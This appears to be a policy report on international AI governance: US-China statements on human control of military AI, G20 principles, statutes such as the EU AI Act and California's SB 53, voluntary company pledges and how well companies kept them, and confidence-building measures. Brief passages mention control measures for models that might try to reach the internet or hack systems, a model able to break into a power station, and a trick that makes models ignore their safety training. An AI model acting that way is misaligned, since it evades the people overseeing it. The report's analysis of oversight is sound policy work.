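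In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, adopted a different kind of text, a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The declaration protects the chips and know-how used in training runs but does not restrict the runs themselves.

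### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have also reached bilateral understandings on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments agree on what their leaders said. The White House announcement at the time and CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, describe it in nearly the same words.

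The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear posture review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new element at Lima was China's agreement. The Lima wording is also narrow. A model may still scan satellite images for a launch, rank targets or advise a president who has minutes to decide, as long as a person makes the decision. The crew of the *Vincennes* had this kind of control when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

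The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but there is much less evidence for it. Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). These two conditions differ in scope. A ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically would break a rule about "any" military decision, but perhaps not one about major actions. And "involved" could mean anything from giving the order to watching a screen.

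China's account is different. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. Xi had already told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always be under human control, as MIRI records. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese readout of the September talks at the White House, reports that he made much the same request there.

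Bessent attended the Shenzhen talks, so he may well be accurately reporting something Xi said aloud. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement released afterwards, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The leaders did issue one document that day, together with President Putin. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear war and the immunity of state officials (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply even with this declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

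Some outlets also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase goes back to Trump, who told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi thought guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters. On the Friday he spoke of implementing "joint guardrails" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). There is therefore a first-hand source for the leaders' shared opinion, but only Trump's word that they decided to act on it. China promised only greater cooperation on AI in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip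 row*.

None of this would limit the training of frontier models, because a government could keep a person in charge of all its weapons and still build any model it liked.

### The G20 in 2026

The United States has used non-binding principles in the G20, a forum of large economies, to discourage regulation. It held the presidency in 2026, and before a September ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anybody, but that governments cite its language when they act at home.

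The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes the ministers agreed on, including "pro-innovation" policy, intellectual property and technical standards. It also announces a separate set of principles, published as the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). MeriTalk's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that governments should apply their existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and keep new regulation for novel matters that existing law cannot adequately handle. This leaves room for a law on frontier models, since a government could argue that no existing law deals with a model that helps someone build a weapon, but whoever wants the law would have to show that existing law is inadequate.

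By the end of November the G20's leaders had adopted nothing on AI, because their Miami summit was not until 14 and 15 December (Cotidianul, *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale*, 2026). AI was one of three main themes on the agenda (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). Diplomats were still arguing over trade rules and had scheduled a last round of drafting for 11 and 12 December (Осколкова, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, 2026).

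### From voluntary texts into statutes

Supporters of soft law often say that it hardens into binding rules. In AI, lawmakers have certainly adopted its wording. The OECD's 2019 definition describes AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives". Congress used that phrase in a 2020 statute, and New York's legislators used it in a bill on frontier models passed in June 2025. The OECD revised its definition in 2023 to cover systems that infer "from the input" they receive how to produce outputs. The revised version appears in the EU's AI Act of 2024 and, slightly shortened, in California's SB 53 of 2025.

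A missing comma also links recital 110 of the AI Act to commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test whether their models made it easier to develop, design, acquire or use weapons, and their text had the phrase "design, acquisition, or use". Three months later the G7 reused the passage in its Hiroshima code but dropped the first comma, leaving the odd phrase "design acquisition". The same phrase appears in the recital, where the EU's legislators list the dangers that "international approaches" have identified.

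This shows that the drafters took wording from the Hiroshima code, but not that the code led them to legislate. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament had voted for duties on the makers of large general models in June 2023, four months before the code was published. Recitals also only explain the articles and create no duties. The articles would probably have required testing and incident reports even without the code.

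The EU has since produced a further voluntary text with a law behind it. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. (They must also notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold.) The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. A developer that signs its chapter on safety agrees to:

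- write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance and says which of them it will not accept
- assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. From August 2026 the Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Code is much more precise than the Hiroshima code, and its reports go to a body with enforcement powers. The developer still chooses the level of risk it will accept, although the AI Office can object.

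California's legislators relied even more on the developers' own promises. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but lets them decide most of what they promise. Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that leading developers already followed many of these practices. For those developers, the law may mainly prevent them from quietly abandoning a practice when it becomes expensive.

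New York's experience suggests that requirements to report information become law more easily than bans on deploying dangerous models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Developers will still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours once the Act takes effect in January 2027.

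Illinois' SB 315 is weaker evidence for the influence of international principles than the California and New York laws because it came after them. Its drafters could have borrowed from those laws without consulting the Hiroshima code.

### The case that voluntary texts postpone law

Governments that wanted less binding regulation also used the Hiroshima code. In November 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general models should follow codes of conduct instead of the binding rules that Parliament wanted. They suggested that these codes might build on the principles that the G7 had issued in October through its "Hiroshima process" on AI. The December compromise kept binding duties, but it took some of its wording from the G7 document and gave codes of practice a large part in explaining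 what the duties meant.

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the logic of such substitution in 2000, for companies facing environmental rules. Suppose campaigners value a law's protection at 10, and winning the law would cost them 6 in time and money. They would gain 4, so they campaign. But if companies adopt a voluntary code worth 5, the law would add only 5 more, which is less than the campaign costs, so the campaigners give up. Any code worth more than 4 would stop them.

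The public gets half the protection that the law would have given it. The campaigners are still better off, with 5 instead of the 4 they would have had if they had fought and won, because they avoid the cost of the fight. This is the most favourable reading of a voluntary text that displaces law, and it fits some cases. It fits AI less well if the people most exposed to the risk take no part in the campaign, because the law would have given them the full 10 at no cost to them.

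Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups were gaining members, which they took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. If the same is true of AI, developers keep voluntary commitments partly because they expect legislation if they don't, and a government that rules out legislation would weaken the voluntary measures it says it prefers. This is a reason to worry about the Carolina Principles even for people who support voluntary codes.

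There are signs that voluntary commitments are displacing binding law on AI, though none is conclusive. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without that exemption. In Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, the Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. By then the companies were voluntarily letting Britain's AI safety institute test some of their models, which may have made a law seem less urgent. Ministers may equally have held back to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

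### Guidelines that became treaties, and some that did not

The trade in hazardous chemicals is one of the clearest cases outside AI of voluntary principles hardening into law. In the 1980s exporters were selling pesticides abroad that their own governments had banned, often to countries without the means to assess them. UN agencies issued two voluntary texts, a code on pesticides in 1985 and guidelines on chemicals in 1987, and in 1989 added a procedure called *prior informed consent* to both. The agencies sent each participating government information about a listed chemical. The government recorded whether it would accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to make sure their companies respected that decision. More than 150 countries took part.

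Governments began negotiating a treaty in 1996 and adopted it at Rotterdam in 1998, with 27 chemicals on its first list. It entered into force in 2004. The political scientist David Victor, who studied the voluntary scheme, argued that governments learned how to run the system by running it. Governments also had an unusually clear interest in making it binding. Importing countries wanted protection, while many exporters preferred a single procedure to bans that differed from country to country. Shipments also have to pass through customs, where officials can stop them.

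Legal force made the Rotterdam Convention's list of chemicals harder to expand. Adding a chemical requires the consent of every party, and since 2006 a handful of countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, although the treaty's own scientific committee recommended it.

Non-binding principles on forests, by contrast, have still not led to a global treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, many rich countries wanted one, but several countries with large tropical forests saw it as a threat to their control over their own land. Governments instead adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. Fifteen years later, the UN adopted another non-binding forest instrument. A UN code of conduct for multinational companies fared worse. Negotiators began work on it in 1977 and abandoned it in 1992.

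Principles can also become binding law in individual jurisdictions while a treaty stalls. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed principles on business and human rights in 2011. France passed a law in 2017 that requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains and prevent them, but the treaty talks that the Council launched in 2014 are still unfinished. AI has so far followed this pattern, with statutes in the EU, California and New York and no sign of a treaty on training frontier models. It also lacks most of what helped bring about the Rotterdam Convention. Models do not pass through customs, and although the Hiroshima questionnaire is a working procedure of a sort, no government can refuse a model based on the answers.

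### Telling the two effects apart

Copied wording can't settle whether voluntary texts speed up legislation or delay it, because a delayed law will borrow phrases too. Suppose 90% of new laws would contain copied wording if voluntary texts sped up legislation, and 75% would if they delayed it. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely, and then found copied wording in a new law, should be only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%, confident that voluntary texts speed up legislation. These percentages are invented, but the real gap is unlikely to be large.

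Comparing subjects within a single field would be more informative. Legislators should take up the subjects in the Hiroshima code before those it omits if voluntary texts lead to law, and after them if voluntary texts displace law. The early results are mixed. The EU, California and New York have all legislated on incident reporting, which is in the code, but California has also legislated on whistleblower protection, which is not in the code.

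Records of how legislators reached their decisions would help more. When a minister withdraws a bill and cites a voluntary code as the reason, that is direct evidence of displacement, particularly if earlier drafts show what the bill would have required. When a legislator adds a duty because companies have been ignoring the code, that is evidence of hardening. The Carolina Principles could provide a test, since Canada argued for a different balance and then joined the consensus. If Canadian ministers later cite the principles against a bill on frontier models, the principles will have displaced law in at least one country, but if ministers introduce such a bill anyway, the principles will have proved as weak as the texts that called for safety.

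## Company pledges to governments and how far they were kept

Companies have also made promises about AI to governments. These are easier to check than declarations between states, because the signatory usually trains the models itself. Researchers have examined the pledges of 2023 and 2024 in some detail, but they have mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

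In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

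The administration set up no procedure for checking whether the companies kept their promises. As the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time, some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the text didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

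The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then on the market. For the September signatories, the administration changed this to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions for 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies each to all 16 companies. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues collected documents by hand, then used an AI search service to look for more.

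Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. This is a modest rate for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published.

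The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met four, or 13%. The averages for the eight commitments differ widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
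| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The average score for protecting model weights depends on how Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, is scored. The paper's introduction gives an average of 17% and counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the charts show Palantir with full marks and the results section gives an average of 22.9%. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 16 companies scored on three indicators could earn 48 points in total, and they earned 8 if Palantir failed all three or 11 if it passed them. Protection of weights ranks last either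 way.

The highest average is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues scored the marking of AI-generated sound and images. They gave all four points to each of the eight companies that made no models producing such content. Without those 32 points, the share of indicators that companies met falls from 53% to 50%.

### From a sentence to a score

One indicator covers insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. The companies committed to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", with protections matching those for their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, mentions an insider risk programme. Amazon failed because the scorers found nothing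 specific to Nova, its main family of models.

The scoring criterion omits the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets. Anthropic's pass therefore shows only that it claimed to have a programme, which may be good or bad. Amazon's failure shows even less, because the company runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may well monitor staff with access to its models without having said so publicly.

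Wang and colleagues failed a company on any indicator for which it had published no evidence, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The 23 indicators outside that commitment cover things a company could do in private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a company might weaken its security by describing it in full. They argue that companies could still disclose more than they do, since at least one company had published enough to pass each indicator on model weight security.

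The seven indicators on public reporting avoid this problem, because a company that does not report on them has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which customers would want to know anyway. But only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported their safety evaluations. This is probably the paper's best evidence of broken promises, although some of the other 11 companies may have had no model that the commitments covered. Microsoft's score, for example, is based on Phi-4, a small model that was arguably no more powerful overall than GPT-4.

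Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments, without giving a date. By the end of 2024 only Anthropic and OpenAI had passed the indicator for this commitment, because they had agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing with the institute's successor in May 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026). Google and Microsoft had by then taken almost three years, but the delay could not be called a breach because they had promised only to work toward sharing information.

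### What the scores leave open

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But Forum members also built the most capable models, which the commitments were mainly about, and membership itself earned them up to two of the 30 points, so the gap doesn't show that joining the Forum makes companies keep their promises.

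The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, by 69% to 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group's extra time to publish explains the gap. They suspect that the July companies' ordinary business already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, this is another example of the selection problem, in which the companies that find promises easiest to keep are the first to make them.

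Wang and colleagues did not score any company that refused to sign, or the conduct of the 16 before they signed. Their results therefore describe only visible compliance. Companies would surely have passed some indicators without a pledge, such as the one on reporting what their models can do. Some failures may also hide an improvement. A company that tested its models for one danger in 2022 and four in 2024 would still have failed the indicator on the range of red teaming, because the commitment listed five areas.

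An earlier check had the opposite weakness because it relied on the companies' private answers. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had adopted red teaming and watermarks and invested in safety research, but had made less progress on sharing information and reporting publicly. The two checks broadly agree, so Wang and colleagues' results are less likely to come only from how they counted silence.

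Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write precise commitments that state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard its weights. Finally, they recommend that governments make sure the public can verify what companies do, for instance by having each company report after six months on what it did to meet each commitment.

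Such a report could also explain what the company would have done without the pledge, which would help show the pledge's effect as well as the company's compliance. But companies would have an obvious motive to claim credit for changes they had already planned, and they do not always judge their own compliance reliably. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

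### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. The companies would assess the risks of their models throughout development, and "as appropriate" before and during training. Each would set its own thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable unless the company could reduce it, and would publish them in a safety framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The companies also promised that in extreme cases they would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Both quotations come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

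Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of signatories to 20. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

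Unlike the White House scores, the publication dates of these frameworks give some evidence that the pledge made at Seoul had an effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the pledge can't have prompted those two. But METR had only three policies to compare in its first report in August 2024, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counts 12 by May 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. xAI released only a draft that month.

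The Seoul deadline very likely made several companies publish a framework, or at least publish it sooner. Drafts of the EU's code of practice already asked for such a framework, which might have given companies another reason to publish. But the EU's duties did not apply until August 2025, so companies preparing for them had no need to finish in the same week of February. Later counts will be weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because the EU and California now require many of the same companies to have a framework.

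Many of the published frameworks, however, leave out part of what the companies promised. In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six do all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down the whole of the central promise, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its pledge to pause. METR recorded only whether a framework contained each element, not whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

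Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the quality of the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues concede may be natural for a field so much younger than those industries. They are more troubled by wording too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

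A company might also ignore a well-written framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and argues for having independent reviewers check. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission such reviews.

### Promises in China and at New Delhi

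In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, adopted their own AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance close to the state. Their promises included red-teaming their models, protecting data and being more open about their systems. As of late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that had signed at Seoul had published a framework. Five companies from elsewhere had not done so either, so it would be unfair to treat this as a Chinese failing.

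Companies promised less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They agreed to share anonymised statistics on AI use and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. The statistics could help governments understand how AI is affecting jobs. But a company could keep both promises without changing how it tests a model for dangerous capabilities or protects its weights.

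Governments are mostly poorly equipped to check any of these pledges. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report rates countries, not companies, so it can't update Wang and colleagues' scores, but it suggests that few governments could have produced such scores themselves.

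### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary pledges. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. The administration then kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). This secrecy removes one of the main reasons for companies to keep their promises, because breaking terms that no outsider has read can't damage a company's reputation.

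The next pledge was public. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not take part. The accord is one page long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promised four layers of control:

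- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes what they find

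The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called it a statement of principles. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

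The wording leaves a larger gap, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One company's monitoring software might stop a training run whenever a model tries to reach the internet, while another's might record the attempt in a log that somebody reads once a month. Both sets of controls could be operating as intended, so both companies could pass. The accord also contains no promise like the one made at Seoul to set thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them. Wang and colleagues had recommended publishing what auditors find, but the passages that The Tribune quotes contain no promise to do so.

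The administration made the accord more precise on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the signatories. According to the White House, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they would implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These dates make it much easier to tell whether a company has broken its pledge, though outsiders will depend on someone disclosing whether the deadlines were met.

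Even full compliance with the accord could change little, because all six companies had published safety frameworks before they signed, and METR found some provision for oversight in each framework. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its framework, so if it hires an auditor, the accord may not be the main reason. There would be stronger evidence that the accord had an effect if a company that had made no such promise before September 2026 hired an auditor, particularly if the auditor's report led the company to change how it monitors a model during training.

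## What a state can promise about work that companies do

Cold War confidence-building measures were designed for military activities that governments command. A defence minister who announces an exercise can ask the general in charge how many tanks will take part, and can cancel the exercise if neighbouring states object. No minister in Washington or Brussels has that kind of authority over a training run at OpenAI or Mistral.

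### The case that private ownership defeats these measures

A sceptic can argue that this difference is fatal. Before a government can reassure a rival about a model that a company is building, it must:

1. know about the work
2. be able to make the company disclose the details
3. be willing to pass them on
4. have enough credibility for the rival to believe it

If any of these conditions fails, the rival learns nothing it can use. The sceptic adds that at least one of them fails for frontier AI almost everywhere, so these measures can't work. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all four would hold only about 24% of the time (0.7^4).

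But only the first two conditions have much to do with private ownership. The Soviet general staff knew about its own manoeuvres and could still conceal them or lie about them. A law that gave governments access to companies' work would therefore answer half of the argument. The other half applies equally to military activity, and states partly addressed it through the measures they agreed at Helsinki and Stockholm.

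### What Washington, Brussels and Beijing can find out

The United States has most of the leading developers but has relied mainly on their cooperation. The Biden administration ordered them to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Since then the federal government has depended on agreements with individual companies and on the voluntary scheme of June 2026 for examining models before release. California can require information that the federal government has to request. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models.

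The US government could demand more from companies. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to require information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. The United States therefore fails the second condition mostly because of policy, which a president could reverse.

The European Union's AI Office can request documents from developers and test their models, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. But most frontier developers are based outside the EU, and the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. If an American company uses a model only for its own research in the United States, the AI Office may never learn that it exists. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, the uses a rival government would most want to ask about.

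Since 2023, China has required companies to file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services, so officials could presumably demand far more, though how often they do so is hard to tell from abroad. Even with this power, Beijing may not know what DeepSeek is training, because officials need to know which questions to ask and need staff who can understand the answers.

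So the first two conditions are partly met in all three places. None of the three governments seems to have complete information about unreleased models, but each could get more by passing a new law or using an existing one.

### One test result on its way abroad

The other two conditions are easier to judge by following a single piece of information. Suppose testers at a Californian company find that an unreleased model can break into a power station's control system with almost no help, and the company holds the model back. The Chinese government would like to know, and the American government might even want to tell it, so that China doesn't mistake a later accident for an attack.

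The company first has to disclose the test result, which is commercially valuable because competitors could learn from it how good the next model will be. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies also keep their plans vague on purpose, both to preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors and because a published rule about what would make them act limits their managers' discretion. Company lawyers also worry that if the model later causes harm, a written warning from the testers could become evidence that the company knew of the danger.

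Warning other developers raises an antitrust problem. When competitors discuss unreleased products and then all delay them, they can look like a cartel, even if their reason was safety. In 2015 Congress protected American companies from antitrust suits for sharing information about cyber threats. That protection might cover a warning about a specific attack method, but it is unlikely to cover a general warning that models were becoming good at designing pathogens.

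Even when a company tells its government about its work, the law may limit what that government can share with other states. US federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. California's frontier AI law allows the state to forward what it receives to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU's AI Act allows officials to share confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement, which the EU could sign more easily with Japan than with China.

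Security classification can prevent a government from sharing any information about a company's finding. American officials may generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own experimental result would usually stay unclassified. But if government testers repeat the experiment, they can classify their report. Government work to confirm a finding may therefore make it harder to share.

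Even a diplomat with permission to share the result might prefer not to. Telling Beijing that an American model can break into power stations reveals a lead and sounds like a threat. A government that was behind would have just as strong a reason to hide its position. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often avoid security agreements that require them to be very open about their capabilities, and are even less willing to limit those capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do the same.

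Another gap can arise when the computers are in a different country from the company. If the company trained the model in a data centre in the Gulf, the host government could count the chips and measure the electricity without knowing what the chips were computing. The American government might know about the model but have no right to enter the building. Unless the two governments agree on who should report the work, both may report it or neither may.

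By the time the information reaches Beijing, it might be a single sentence saying that an American developer has found a risk and is managing it. Beijing couldn't tell which model was involved, how serious the risk was, or whether the message was a boast. Shoker and colleagues suggest that governments exchange the results of tests and red teaming, starting with joint exercises and sharing the prompts themselves once they trust each other more. This would protect trade secrets about design, but it wouldn't help in the power station example, where the ability itself is sensitive. It would work better for a shared weakness, such as a trick that makes both American and Chinese models ignore their safety training.

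### The yearly forms on biology

Governments have been trying for almost forty years to report on dual-use work in laboratories they do not run. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and much of it belongs to companies and universities. In 1986 the member states agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

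Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, describe the forms, which cover:

- research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment
- biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- scientific publications
- national laws and regulations
- past offensive programmes
- vaccine factories

A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject. Every spring, an official in each participating country has to collect the answers from ministries, agencies, universities and companies. In many countries that official has no legal authority to demand them, the head of the convention's support unit said in a briefing (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). The year before, the unit had polled about 60 participants at a workshop for these officials. About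 42% had held the job for two years or less, and almost half said they needed guidance or substantial help to do it. The sceptic's second condition is therefore not met in biology either, but governments still send in the forms.

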